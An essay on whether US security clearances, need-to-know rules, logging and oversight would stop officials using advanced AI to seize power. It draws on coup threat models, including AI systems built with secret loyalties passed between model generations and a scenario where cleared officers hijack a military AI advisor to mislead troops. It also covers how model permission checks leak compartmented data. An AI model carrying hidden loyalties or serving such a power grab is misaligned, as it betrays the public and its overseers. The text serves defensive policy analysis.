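# Security clearance and need-to-know controls as a safeguard against AI-enabled concentration of power in government

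## The danger and the controls in outline

An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of state power, by one person or a small group, that depends on advanced AI. Heads of state, senior officers and the executives of leading AI companies are best placed to attempt one because they are most likely to have access to the strongest systems. Governments already limit who may use sensitive systems. The United States does so mainly by vetting people (security clearance), dividing access according to what each job requires (need-to-know), recording use, and reporting to Congress. Officials built these controls largely to keep secrets from outsiders and disloyal insiders. It is an open question whether they would also stop a trusted official from using very capable AI for personal ends.

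### Why seizing power has taken many people

Rulers depend on other people to do most of the work of governing. Soldiers and police apply the force, civil servants run the offices, and taxpayers fund both, so they all have some say in what a ruler can do. Dean Ball's *These Parchment Barriers* (2026) starts from David Hume's observation that political leaders have only opinion to support them. Ball, who works on OpenAI's Strategic Futures team but gives the views as his own, thinks autonomous weapons, automated offices and revenue from data centres may soon end rulers' dependence on other people and leave the public with little or nothing to bargain with.

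Coups show the dependence most clearly. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a 2025 podcast interview, the researcher Tom Davidson distinguishes military coups, in which officers use troops to take over, from executive coups, in which a sitting leader removes the checks on the office one by one. His account of military coups follows Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Singh argues that soldiers do not want to fight each other, so most of them will side with whoever they expect to win. The plotters therefore have to convince every unit that the others have already joined them, which is why they head for the radio station. Some plotters gather the generals, announce that everyone in the room has agreed, and count on nobody objecting. A tenth of an army can win this way even if most soldiers prefer the old government, because those soldiers have no safe way to find out that they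 are in the majority.

Plotters who seize power still need other people's cooperation afterwards. Davidson mentions a coup in Ghana after which discontent spread so widely that the country returned to a more democratic government. In an executive coup, the leader needs cooperation earlier, because officials have to carry out each step and must be given a justification they can accept. Davidson adds that American soldiers are loyal to the Constitution and expect the same of each other, so a president would struggle to enlist them. Sufficiently capable AI could do the work of these officials and soldiers without needing a justification or being loyal to the Constitution.

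### Three risk factors

Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out the threat at length in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, a research institute that works on AI strategy. They name three risk factors: AI that is openly loyal to one leader, AI with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to capabilities far stronger than anyone else's.

Open loyalty could come about without any plot. Suppose a government under pressure from a rival power buys robots to replace soldiers, and the developers train them to obey both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first. In some cases the robots would carry out an illegal order that soldiers might have refused. Writing a better rule is hard because in a constitutional crisis the authorities disagree about what is legal. Some developers do try to build in refusals. In its constitution for Claude, which describes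 how the model should behave, Anthropic tells Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. The passage, which *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* quotes, compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. Such refusals don't stop someone who has a guardrail-free model, a version without the training or filters that make the public version refuse. Forethought notes that employees of AI companies already use versions with few guardrails.

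An AI system with a secret loyalty appears to serve the institution that runs it while it works for someone else. Forethought considers an executive at a leading AI company the most likely person to create one. The executive could have AI systems build the loyalty into the next generation of models, which would pass it on to later generations until such models reach the armed forces. In 2025 Forethought thought this would be very difficult to do unnoticed because it would take a lot of technical work. Automating that work could remove the human developers who would be likely to notice. Vetting staff at the ministry that buys the system does little to help once the secret loyalty is in the model.

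### Exclusive access

Both kinds of loyalty become dangerous mainly when governments and armies have deployed AI widely. Exclusive access can be dangerous without such deployment, and it is the risk factor most closely related to security clearances. The danger comes from the gap in capabilities between the few who have access and everyone else. Forethought argues that if everyone had the same capabilities, a small group would still find it hard to take over a country, because others could use the same tools to resist.

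A gap in capability can open between AI projects. As of April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever topped the leaderboard of GPQA Diamond, a difficult test of scientific knowledge. Forethought expects the field to narrow further as costs rise, citing an estimate that the largest training run would cost over a billion dollars by the start of 2027. The first project to automate AI research might quickly gain a lead over its rivals, then extend it by buying up chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors or sabotaging them. Governments could also merge the projects into one, as a congressional commission has urged. Even without a merger, developers use new models internally for months before releasing them. Once AI speeds up research, a delay of a few months could mean an enormous difference in capability.

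It can also open within a single project, if senior officials keep access that others lose. As models become more dangerous, a company or agency has good reason to let fewer people use them, but the people at the top may escape the restriction. A chief executive could demand unmonitored access, citing productivity or legal liability, and a head of state or a general could do so citing national security. Employees would find either demand hard to resist. Automation could also reduce the number of people with access, because researchers now use the strongest models for their work and would no longer need them if AI took over that work. The few who still had access might also be able to hide how strong their systems are, since in April 2025 no rule required developers to disclose the capabilities of models that they used only internally.

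Exclusive access to very capable AI could help a leader design weapons, break into military networks or outmanoeuvre opponents. An executive coup is usually a long struggle between the leader and the courts, legislators and parties that stand in the way. As Davidson explains on the AXRP podcast, a leader who controls such AI and denies those opponents anything similar has an advantage throughout the struggle.

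In one of Forethought's scenarios, officers with security clearances help stage a coup. A military has come to rely on AI for strategic advice, and most personnel use the same system because it is better than the others. As tension with a foreign adversary grows, some high-ranking officials decide that the civilian government will ruin national security. They include the handful of officers cleared to use the most advanced cyber capabilities, who hack the advice system and use it to tell all personnel at once that a coup has broad support in the military and has already succeeded. The plotters occupy the key government buildings and set up an interim government, and they meet no serious opposition from within the military.

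The officers' tools serve the same purpose as the radio station in Singh's account, but more effectively. The scenario is invented, so it isn't evidence of how likely such a coup is, and Forethought doesn't say whether anyone was reviewing how the officers used their tools. But it illustrates the problem well, because the plotters are on the access list. In another scenario, the President is one of the few people with access, and when the legislature opposes him, he hacks the country's own automated forces and imposes martial law.

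### How researchers judge the threat

All of this depends on AI surpassing top human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power, including weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and cyber offence. Forethought states this assumption openly. It wrote in April 2025 that AI still fell far short of this level, but that many researchers and industry leaders thought it plausible that AI would reach it within five or ten years.

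Some writers doubt that rulers will ever be able to do without human helpers. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (2026) argues that AI systems need engineers to build, maintain and retrain them, and that a ruler cannot judge the engineers' work. A dictator who automates the police therefore comes to depend on a smaller and more opaque group, who could delay an alert by a few hours on the day of a rebellion. The security specialist Bruce Schneier co-wrote a *Foreign Affairs* article making the same case. *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (Lian, 2026) argues that surveillance still leaves enforcement to henchmen, who can shirk, defect or disobey. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) adds that any system for predicting dissent needs a threshold. A low threshold leads the regime to punish loyal people, who then turn against it, while a high one lets real threats through.

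These are good arguments about autocracies using AI of roughly the present kind. But the engineers have power over the ruler only while AI cannot maintain AI, and *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* limits its claim to the foreseeable future. Much of the disagreement with Forethought is therefore about how capable AI will become. The objection is also stronger against open loyalty than against exclusive access. The cleared officers deceive the army for a day or so rather than replace it with machines, and a few people with the right tools might manage that deception well before anyone could run a state without staff.

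Other writers take the danger as seriously as Forethought does. Ball calls concentration of power the largest category of risk in the long run. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) raises the possibility of "snap coups" by whoever controls a superintelligent system, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that automated militaries could make coups more likely, including coups by people already in office. But both papers cite Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, so they are weaker evidence than independent confirmation would be.

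The broadest measure of opinion is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 272 experts about 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. Those who rated power centralisation gave it a mean severity of 3.47 out of 5, just behind the three top risks at 3.49. They put the chance of catastrophic harm from it by 2030 at 18% if governments and companies carry on as they are, and at 11% if they take pragmatic precautions. Of all the experts, 23.5% named it among their three greatest concerns. The category is much wider than coups and includes the unfair distribution of AI's benefits. A financial loss of more than $100 billion also counts as a catastrophe, so an expert worried about monopoly and an expert worried about a coup could have given the same answer. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of belief, not calibrated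 frequencies.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a useful standard. Concentrated power does not by itself show that catastrophe will follow, so anyone who predicts one has to explain how influence turns harmful and why the available means of correction fail. For government officials, those means include clearance, need-to-know, logging and legislative oversight.

### The four controls

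A security clearance is a finding that a person is eligible for access to classified information up to a given level. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023), a federal agency makes the finding, generally after a background investigation into traits such as loyalty, honesty, judgement and openness to coercion. The three levels reflect how much unauthorised disclosure would harm national security: "damage" for Confidential, "serious damage" for Secret and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. Two categories, mostly at the Top Secret level, have stricter rules. Sensitive compartmented information (SCI) concerns intelligence sources and methods, and "TS/SCI" means Top Secret eligibility together with access to such information. Special access programmes are highly sensitive projects and policies. The President, the Vice President, members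 of Congress and Supreme Court justices need no clearance.

A clearance does not by itself entitle its holder to see any particular file. Under the need-to-know rule, an authorised holder of the information must also decide that the person asking for it needs it for a lawful government function. Agencies often apply the rule through compartments, which are bodies of information or programmes open only to people on their own access lists. In practice, such a compartment would restrict the cyber tools in Forethought's scenario to a handful of officers.

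Logging applies once a user has access. An audit log records who used a system, when, and what they did, but it is of little use unless someone reads it. Logs of AI use are hard to interpret. Forethought observes that a search for software flaws looks much the same whether the user means to repair them or exploit them, and that some preparations for a coup overlap with lawful activity such as lobbying. A reviewer may be able to recognize misuse only from a pattern across many sessions, and only if they know the user's duties.

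Legislative oversight brings in people from outside the executive branch. Congressional committees can question officials about secret programmes and withhold money, but they depend on what the executive tells them. For the most sensitive covert actions, the executive may tell only the Gang of Eight: the leaders of both parties in each chamber and the most senior member from each party on each intelligence committee.

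### Keeping a secret and limiting a power

The classification levels are all defined in terms of disclosure. This makes sense for documents, where the main fear is that an unauthorized person will read them, but an authorized person can misuse a capability without disclosing anything. The officers in Forethought's scenario could take power without leaking anything, so the system could protect its secrets perfectly until they announced the new government. The secrecy would also help them, since few outsiders could know what tools they had.

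Limiting a power means constraining what people may do with access they already have. A rule that two people must approve an action limits a power, even if both hold every clearance. A background check limits a power only indirectly, by predicting who will behave well.

The test for each control is whether it constrains a senior official who already has lawful access. Such an official has passed the vetting or never needed it, has a need to know because of their post, and may supervise the people who review the logs. A control constrains this official only if someone else can stop or expose the misuse in time and the official cannot dismiss, overrule or bypass that person.

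## How a person gets a security clearance

Suppose a defence agency wants to hire a software engineer for a cyber programme, in a job that requires a Top Secret clearance. She can't apply for the clearance herself. The agency has to decide that the job requires access to classified information and then sponsor her, usually after making a conditional job offer. If she worked for a contractor, her employer would send the request to the agency, which would decide whether to start the process.

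President Clinton's executive order *Access to Classified Information* (1995) sets the basic rules. Agencies must keep the number of people eligible for access to the minimum their work requires, and nobody becomes eligible merely because of rank, title or position. Generals and most senior appointees therefore go through the same process as an engineer. The President is exempt, and so are some White House staff unless the President directs otherwise.

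### The questionnaire and the investigation

The engineer fills in a questionnaire about her background, usually Standard Form 86. She also agrees in writing that investigators may obtain her bank records, credit reports and foreign travel records while she has access and for three years afterwards. They may use that consent only if they have credible reason to think that she is passing secrets to a foreign power, has excessive debts or unexplained wealth, or had the chance to disclose secrets that have gone missing. A senior official who used a cyber tool against domestic opponents, but leaked nothing and grew no richer, would not give investigators any of these grounds.

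The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out about 95% of federal background investigations. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Transitions* (2024), every investigation verifies citizenship, checks fingerprints and reviews federal, state and local records. Other checks depend on the post, and some investigations include a polygraph. In 2023 DCSA charged other agencies $420 for the less thorough of the two usual clearance investigations and $5,410 for the other. The FBI has traditionally investigated nominees for Cabinet posts. A president-elect can ask for faster investigations of these nominees, but the standards stay the same.

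The latest official processing times come from the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) by the Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body responsible for reforming vetting. The council counts Top Secret cases as "high risk" and Secret cases as "moderate risk", and it has just begun to report on all investigations instead of the fastest 90%. The latest figures for contractors come from ClearanceJobs, a recruitment and news site, which reported them from a meeting with DCSA officials.

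| Measure | Top Secret | Secret | Official target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation only, all cases, April to June 2026 | 82 days | 57 days | 45 and 15 days |
| Whole process, fastest 90% of cases, January to March 2026 | 148 days | 85 days | 75 and 40 days |
| Whole process, defence contractors | 243 days | 197 days | not given |

For contractors seeking a Top Secret clearance, the decision takes longer (126 days) than the investigation (97 days). All these figures should be treated with some caution, because GAO, the audit office that works for Congress, has found the government's data on clearance times too unreliable for proper oversight. GAO has also reported that the average time for a first Top Secret clearance increased between 2022 and 2025, so the recent improvement follows several years of longer waits.

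The number of people with clearances is also uncertain. The government's last published full count is from October 2019, when about 4.2 million people held a clearance, including 1.38 million with Top Secret. More recent figures cover only the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense. ClearanceJobs puts the total at roughly 5.5 million eligible people in early fiscal 2026, of whom 2.2 to 2.4 million had access. That total excludes four large intelligence agencies but includes people who remain eligible after leaving their jobs, so it doesn't show how much the cleared population has grown since 2019. On any of these counts, requiring a Top Secret clearance alone would do little to narrow the group of people who might use a powerful system.

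### What the adjudicators look for

After the investigation, an adjudicator decides whether the engineer is an acceptable risk. Federal employees, not contractors, make these decisions, although 39 agencies now use software to settle the simpler cases. DCSA's *Personnel Vetting* (2025) reports that the agency makes 85% of all national security clearance decisions.

Adjudicators apply the *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), issued by the Director of National Intelligence as Security Executive Agent, the official who sets vetting policy. They weigh all thirteen guidelines together, an approach officials call the whole-person concept. An old offence may count for little if the engineer was young, reported it herself and has since changed. A single serious problem can still be enough to refuse her, and so can a run of minor ones that suggests poor judgement. If doubt remains,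 the adjudicator must resolve it against her, in favour of national security.

Guidelines A to C cover allegiance to the United States, foreign influence and foreign preference. Under foreign influence, an adjudicator might ask about an applicant's relative abroad, a flatmate with foreign ties or a share in an overseas business, because such ties could divide the applicant's loyalties or let a foreign government pressure her. Deep and long-standing ties to the United States count in her favour.

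A separate guideline covers finances, since a person with large debts may be tempted to sell secrets. The White House order also requires financial disclosure reports from people who regularly handle the most sensitive material, such as the identities of covert agents or the design of codes. These reports must also cover their spouses and dependent children.

Most of the other guidelines deal with conduct: sexual behaviour, alcohol, drugs, crime, psychological conditions, outside activities and personal conduct in general. Lying on the questionnaire is itself serious, because the process relies on applicants to tell the truth. The last two guidelines, on handling protected information and using information technology, come closest to covering how someone behaves with a sensitive system. The process judges people and has no equivalent for an AI agent that holds credentials on a classified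 network. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) finds the same gap in most of the government's rules on insider threats.

### Whether the allegiance guideline covers misuse of office

Guideline A is the one that should catch someone planning a coup. The Security Executive Agent accepts that there is "no positive test for allegiance", so adjudicators look for warning signs. One is involvement in, or support for, sabotage, espionage, treason, terrorism or sedition against the United States. Another is association or sympathy with people who use force, or other illegal or unconstitutional means, for ends such as overthrowing or influencing the government, stopping officials from doing their duties, or preventing others from exercising their constitutional rights.

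None of this requires a foreign connection, and as written it fits a domestic coup fairly well. It would cover an official of any rank who worked with others to shut a state legislature by unlawful means.

The guideline is harder to apply to an official who misuses lawful authority. Much of it depends on the means being illegal or unconstitutional, which people would dispute in an executive coup. The leader will have lawyers to argue that each step is legal. An adjudicator who rejected their argument would be a civil servant ruling, in effect, that the head of the executive branch was violating the Constitution. The adjudicator's own agency, which is part of that branch, makes the final decision.

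Adjudicators work from evidence of what people have already done, supported or joined. The cleared officers in Forethought's scenario might have had clean records until they concluded that the civilian government would ruin national security, and Guideline A does not disqualify anyone for holding that opinion. Guideline A would apply to them once they began to plot, but someone would have to discover the plot and report it.

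Guideline A also does not deal directly with loyalty to a leader. The White House order requires freedom from "conflicting allegiances", which an adjudicator could perhaps stretch to cover an official who puts a president above the law. But Guideline A refers to placing another country's interests above those of the United States. Henderson (2019), in a commentary on the guideline, observes that most of what people consider questions of allegiance falls under the two foreign guidelines, while Guideline A concerns unlawful speech and action. An adjudicator therefore has very little basis for objecting to an official whose ambitions are entirely domestic and who has not yet broken the law.

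### Access before the investigation ends

If the decision is favourable, the engineer signs a nondisclosure agreement. It warns her that disclosing or keeping classified information without authority, or handling it carelessly, could damage the country, and it sets out the penalties.

About 80% of people going through vetting start work well before this point, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), though only around half of agencies supplied data. These people have a preliminary determination, which an agency makes from clean forms, fingerprints and a few of the most informative checks. It lets them begin the job while the full investigation continues, but does not itself give them access to classified information.

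Interim access to classified information has tighter rules. Under the White House order, an agency may grant it only in exceptional circumstances, when official work cannot wait for the investigation to finish. Security staff authorised by the agency head must make the decision after at least minimum checks and record a justification. The access covers only the particular categories of information that the work requires. The agency must speed up the investigation and tell the employee in writing that further access depends on passing it. If the employee fails, access ends at once. Any other agency considering sharing classified information with the employee must be told that the access is temporary.

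Separate provisions cover more unusual cases. Someone who already has a clearance can receive access at a higher level for up to 180 days, for a need the agency doesn't expect to recur. The head of an intelligence agency, or a deputy acting for the head, can allow temporary access to SCI. In an emergency, an agency head can let otherwise ineligible people see classified information to respond to an imminent threat or defend the homeland. The Congressional Research Service also lists a waiver that lets the heads of defence components grant access despite problems that would normally rule it out, if they judge that the benefit outweighs the security concern. In each case, the agency that wants the person to have access makes the decision. These rules protect fairly well against a careless appointment, but much less against an agency head who wants trusted allies in place quickly.

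### Keeping a clearance and losing it

Investigators used to reinvestigate everyone with a Top Secret clearance at least every five years. At the end of June 2026 DCSA stopped offering these reinvestigations, with a few exceptions, and agencies now rely on continuous vetting. Automated checks search various records and alert security staff to any match. The number of alerts awaiting further investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000 between April and June. The Performance Accountability Council rates its own progress on managing risk as "poor" because improvements to continuous vetting are late.

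The checks can find things that nobody reported, which is an improvement over a review every five years. They can pick up an arrest from court records, for example, but if someone uses an authorised tool to search a government network for flaws, vetting staff depend on the person's agency or colleagues to tell them. Under the White House order, employees are expected to report anything that raises doubts about a colleague's eligibility.

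When such information arrives, the adjudicator considers whether the person reported it voluntarily and answered questions truthfully, and whether to suspend the clearance until the case is settled. The adjudicator may recommend letting the person keep the clearance with a warning or conditions to manage the risk. Otherwise the person can lose it. The order then entitles them to a written explanation, the documents behind the decision where the law allows, a lawyer at their own expense, a chance to reply, and an appearance in person. They can appeal to a panel of at least three people, two of them from outside the security field.

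The agency head has considerable control over this process. The head appoints the appeal panel and may decide the appeal personally instead. The head or principal deputy can also withhold any of the procedures by certifying that providing it would reveal classified information and damage national security. The order makes that certification conclusive, along with any finding that an employee no longer needs access. Courts generally do not review clearance decisions. An agency head could therefore use these powers to remove a subordinate who objected to an abuse, and the order gives subordinates no comparable power over the head.

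### How well vetting predicts misconduct

The council's quarterly report measures how quickly agencies vet people and how many they have enrolled in continuous vetting, but not how often the people they clear later do harm. Individual cases show that vetting misses some people who go on to do harm. Pistillo and colleagues list several insiders who had authorised access, including Robert Hanssen of the FBI, Ana Montes of the Defense Intelligence Agency and Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency. The list can't give a failure rate, because it leaves out the people whom vetting turned away or deterred and those whom nobody has caught.

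Prediction would be difficult even with a very good test, because serious betrayal is rare. In 2019, 1.38 million people had Top Secret clearances. Suppose, hypothetically, that 100 of them were going to betray their trust, and that a test could identify 90 of those 100 while wrongly flagging 5% of everyone else. It would flag about 69,000 loyal people along with the 90. Agencies would turn away more than 700 loyal people for each traitor they stopped if they refused everyone flagged, but if they cleared most of those people, they would probably clear most of the 90 too.

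A warning sign found in a background check may not reach the person's unit, as happened with Jack Teixeira, a junior computer specialist in the Massachusetts Air National Guard who maintained a network that carries TS/SCI material. The Department of the Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023) reports that his background check turned up some negative information. Adjudicators weighed it under the whole-person concept and approved him for TS/SCI in June 2021. The inspector general found indications that he could have been subject to closer monitoring, but the adjudicators did not give his unit the details, which units do not routinely receive. The FBI estimated that he began posting classified information on Discord, a social media platform, as early as February 2022.

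His colleagues then saw several warning signs themselves. In the summer of 2022 someone saw him reading intelligence that he didn't need for his work and told his supervisor, who put nothing in writing. In September a colleague saw him copying something from an intelligence product onto a sticky note. His superiors told him to shred it, but nobody checked what it said or whether he had done so. In October he asked such detailed questions at a briefing that those in charge suspected he was drawing on secret material, and they ordered him to stop his research. In January 2023 another member of the unit caught him reading intelligence unrelated to his work again. This time security officials heard about it, but the account they received greatly understated what had happened. The FBI arrested him in April.

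The inspector general, writing before the criminal case was over, concluded that three people knew they had a duty to report and deliberately did not. Some in the unit feared that security officials might "overreact". If any of the three had made a proper report, the leaks might have ended several months earlier. Fifteen airmen faced disciplinary or administrative action, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF Report Faults Lax Security Culture in Unit of Airman*, and the wing commander lost his post.

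Teixeira's supervisors outranked him and had little to fear from him, yet they kept most of what they knew from the people who could have cut off his access. Someone who noticed a general using a cyber tool oddly would have to report a superior, who might be able to end their access first.

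## How need-to-know divides access

Even a general with every clearance must also have a need-to-know before opening a particular file. Under *Executive Order 12968* (Clinton, 1995), a person has a need-to-know only if someone who lawfully holds the information decides that the person must see that particular information to "perform or assist in" government work that is lawful and authorised.

### Who decides, about what and for which purpose

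Whoever lawfully holds the information decides whether to share it. The holder may be an analyst or a programme manager and need not outrank the person asking. Before sharing anything, the holder must confirm that the other person is eligible and needs the information, and must challenge requests that "do not appear well-founded". A captain is therefore formally required to question a general whose request seems unfounded, although doing so carries much the same risks as reporting the general.

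A need-to-know decision concerns specific information. Clinton used a separate term, "need for access", for the classification level a job requires. An agency determines that level when it sponsors someone for a clearance.

The purpose of access has to be lawful and authorised. An official who wants the positions of army units in order to arrest political opponents fails this part of the test, whatever the official's rank. But the holder of the information has to judge the purpose in advance, mostly from what the official says. The words "assist in" make the test easy to meet, because nearly everyone on a senior official's staff assists in some government function. Agencies must end an employee's access once the need has passed, but the definition does not cover what the employee does with the information in the meantime. The need-to-know test does not bind the President or the Vice President,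 because Clinton left both out of his definition of an employee.

### Compartments and access lists

If everyone who held a secret could decide whom to share it with, it could spread widely even if each decision was reasonable. A compartment prevents this by leaving the decision to the people who run the programme, who keep a list of everyone allowed in. In some cases, people who are not on the list may not even know that the programme exists.

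Officials call joining the list being "read in". Typically someone nominates the candidate and explains the need, security staff check eligibility, and the candidate attends a briefing on what the compartment protects and signs an agreement. The formal word for this in intelligence compartments is "indoctrination", and the Department of Defense manual on SCI treats it as a separate step from eligibility. When the job ends, the person is "read out", which means they attend a debriefing, acknowledge that they must still keep the secret, and lose access. The Department of Defense's *DoDM 5205.07-V2* (2015) covers nomination, debriefing and revocation for special access programmes, and its *DoDM 5205.07* (2025) has since reissued the general security procedures.

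The head of the agency that created a special access programme sets the procedures for admitting people to it. For intelligence programmes, Clinton gave that power to the Director of Central Intelligence. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Director of National Intelligence now sets the standards for access to SCI, subject to the President's direction. These powers give an agency head a way to bring in loyal allies besides temporary clearances. As a partial check, if someone needs temporary access above their usual level to another agency's information, that agency must agree. Congress receives separate reports on special access programmes.

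On a network, software applies the lists. Under role-based access control, a user's permissions come with their job, so every Iraq analyst can open the Iraq reports. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) explains that attribute-based access control extends this to any property of the user, the document or the setting. A rule might require a Top Secret clearance, membership of a named compartment and a terminal inside a secure building. Software can check all of these reliably, but they don't show why the user wants the file. Jack Teixeira's colleagues, rather than the software, noticed that he was reading intelligence he didn't need.

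### Sharing too little and sharing too much

The argument over how tightly to restrict access goes back to the attacks of 11 September 2001. By early 2000 the CIA knew that one of the future hijackers had an American visa and that another had flown to Los Angeles, but it did not put them on a watchlist until late August 2001. In its 2004 report, the 9/11 Commission questioned the assumption behind need-to-know that someone can tell in advance who will need a piece of information. An analyst can't ask for a report without knowing it exists. The commission wanted agencies to share information by default much more often, and Congress and the White House largely agreed.

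Agencies then opened up their databases. The State Department made diplomatic cables available on the military's Secret-level network, where a very large number of people could read them. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied about 250,000 cables and hundreds of thousands of military reports and gave them to WikiLeaks. The push for openness was still under way that year. The Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* records that President Obama signed the Reducing Over-Classification Act in October. Newspapers began publishing the cables the next month, and the State Department cut its database off from the network. In 2013 Edward Snowden, whose work as a systems administrator gave him unusually wide access, took a large collection of documents from the National Security Agency.

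Both lessons are sound, but they conflict. The commission asked whether a warning would reach the right analyst, while the leaks showed what a junior employee with broad access could give away. Neither lesson concerns a senior official who uses information for personal power. Wide sharing puts more information within such an official's reach, but it also gives more people the knowledge they need to notice something wrong.

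### Using a model without learning a secret

Need-to-know controls who may learn a fact, but not what someone may do with a capable AI model. Suppose an officer asks a model to find a way into a ministry's network, then has it write a different message to each battalion commander, designed to keep that commander's troops in barracks. The officer might do all this without asking for or reading anything classified, so no holder of a secret would have a request to challenge.

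Applying need-to-know to AI models also raises a legal difficulty. Need-to-know applies to classified information, and Obama's 2009 order on classification allows officials to classify information only if the government owns it, controls it or had it produced. A general-purpose model that a company built and sells to the public does not obviously qualify. An agency might be able to classify a version adapted for its own use, put it in a compartment and keep a list of permitted users. But such a list would not restrain the people on it, as in Forethought's coup scenario.

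Military plans make this gap more important. The Department of War (2026) set out its AI strategy in a January memo from the Secretary, Pete Hegseth. One project is to develop AI agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", where the kill chain is the steps from finding a target to striking it. Another is to give leading models to the department's three million civilian and military personnel at all classification levels. Need-to-know was designed to control access to files, and which files these models can open is a separate question from which officials get the most capable models.

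### One model connected to three compartments

Most organisations connect an AI model to their documents through retrieval-augmented generation. When a user asks a question, software searches the documents for relevant passages and gives them to the model, which uses them to write an answer. If the software searches with a single account that can read everything, anyone who can question the model can in effect read everything too.

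A hypothetical agency has three compartments. The first covers weaknesses in the army's communications and has 200 readers. The second covers the readiness of units near the capital and has 150, and the third covers the travel plans of civilian leaders and has 100. Four people are on all three lists and, for simplicity, nobody is on exactly two. The lists have 450 entries in total, but each of those four people appears three times, so there are 450 − 8 = 442 different readers.

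The agency connects one model to all three compartments and lets all 442 people use it. The information each person can obtain depends on whether the software checks that person's own permissions before it retrieves anything.

| Operator's access | Number of people | Without per-user checks | With per-user checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communications only | 196 | all three compartments | communications |
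| Unit readiness only | 146 | all three compartments | unit readiness |
| Travel plans only | 96 | all three compartments | travel plans |
| All three lists | 4 | all three compartments | all three compartments |

Without the checks, the number of people who can combine the three compartments rises from 4 to 442. Any of them could ask the model for the day next month when the civilian leaders will be away and the units most likely to defend them will be least able to move or receive orders. Because no single compartment contains that answer, the access lists kept it from nearly everyone before the model could combine the compartments on request.

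With the checks, an operator on the travel list gets only travel plans, and the number of people who can combine all three sets of reports falls back to four. The model still helps those four a good deal. Without it, they would have to read the reports themselves, because no assistant outside their group could lawfully see all three sets. The model can do the work in minutes. The checks therefore protect the compartments from the other 438 people but do not stop the four from combining them, and those four are likely to be among the most senior. An administrator who can edit the lists effectively has the same access.

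Shared conversations need a stricter rule. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) proposes that an answer should use only material that every participant is allowed to see. If one of the four people with access to all three compartments brought in a colleague who was only on the readiness list, the software would retrieve only readiness documents. For three people who were each on a different single list, it would retrieve nothing. The same rule applies to fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on chosen documents. Only the four could use a model fine-tuned on all three compartments.

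### How well the permission checks work

Software can check permissions at different points. An agency can give each compartment its own collection of documents, so that a search of one never reaches another. *Privacy Conductor* and other designs check permissions before a request reaches the document store. A common method is to label every passage with the people or groups allowed to read it and search only the passages that match the user. The easiest method to build is to search everything and then discard whatever the user isn't allowed to see.

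*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates separate collections as the strongest protection. It rates discarding forbidden passages after retrieval as insufficient alone, because the store has already released them. Labels fall between the two, though a policy change can mean relabelling every passage. Separate collections become harder to manage as the number of compartments grows. An agency that wanted a collection for every possible combination would need seven for three compartments (2³ − 1) and 1,023 for ten.

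The test results mostly support checking permissions early. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 studies, cites one in which retrieving first and filtering afterwards exposed unauthorised material in 86.1% of basic queries. Checks inside the database eliminated leaks between separate groups of users. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026), which tested AI systems with stored memories, found forbidden items in 82% of the texts assembled for the model when the software ignored permissions. When the software checked permissions before ranking the results, there were none in 200,000. In the same tests, however, filtering afterwards also kept every forbidden item from the model. The two findings may be compatible, since a store can release a passage that a working filter then removes. The main risk of late filtering is that nothing else keeps forbidden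 material from the model if the filter fails.

In the *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* tests, users also found more of the material they were entitled to with the early checks than with an unrestricted search, presumably because forbidden items no longer took up places in the results. This weakens the practical argument that a model should see everything because restrictions make its searches less useful.

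These results depend on accurate labels. Liu and colleagues describe a retrieval system that remained vulnerable when 5% to 10% of its documents had the wrong labels. They also cite a company filter that caught only about 74% of what it should have when users left project names out of their questions. Any agency that loads decades of old reports into a document store should expect some to be mislabeled.

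Another approach is to make the model itself respect permissions. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) steers a model's internal activity towards answers suited to the user's permissions. This cut violations by up to 86.5%, which leaves roughly one in seven even in the best case. The method may be useful as a second barrier, but on its own it would be poor protection for the names of secret agents.

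*Privacy Conductor* goes further and argues that nobody should trust a language model to decide who ought to receive a document. Its gate sits outside the model and applies a policy written by an accountable authority, without reading the user's request. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) favours decisions that also consider the user's apparent intent, arguing that ordinary permission rules can hardly constrain a model once it has the material. This approach is closer to Clinton's definition, which takes purpose into account. However, users can defeat it more easily by lying about their intentions, which would not affect a gate that doesn't read their requests. For a senior official already on every list, purpose is the only part of the test left to apply, and it is the part software is least able to judge.

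Researchers have also studied authorised users less than other kinds of attacker. Of the 118 studies that Liu and colleagues surveyed, 47 considered outsiders, 39 considered attackers who plant malicious documents, and only 16 considered authorised users.

### How classified systems handle permissions

Little is public about how the government's own systems divide access. The most detailed account is German's (2026) *Fortune* article, *These startups are racing to make AI safe*, which relies heavily on companies selling the technology. In the systems it describes, a commercial model runs on secure servers and secret documents are kept in separate libraries. An analyst working on Iraq can search a library for that job. That library holds no classified documents on China, so no question, however clever, can extract any. Many of the systems also delete questions and answers when a session ends.

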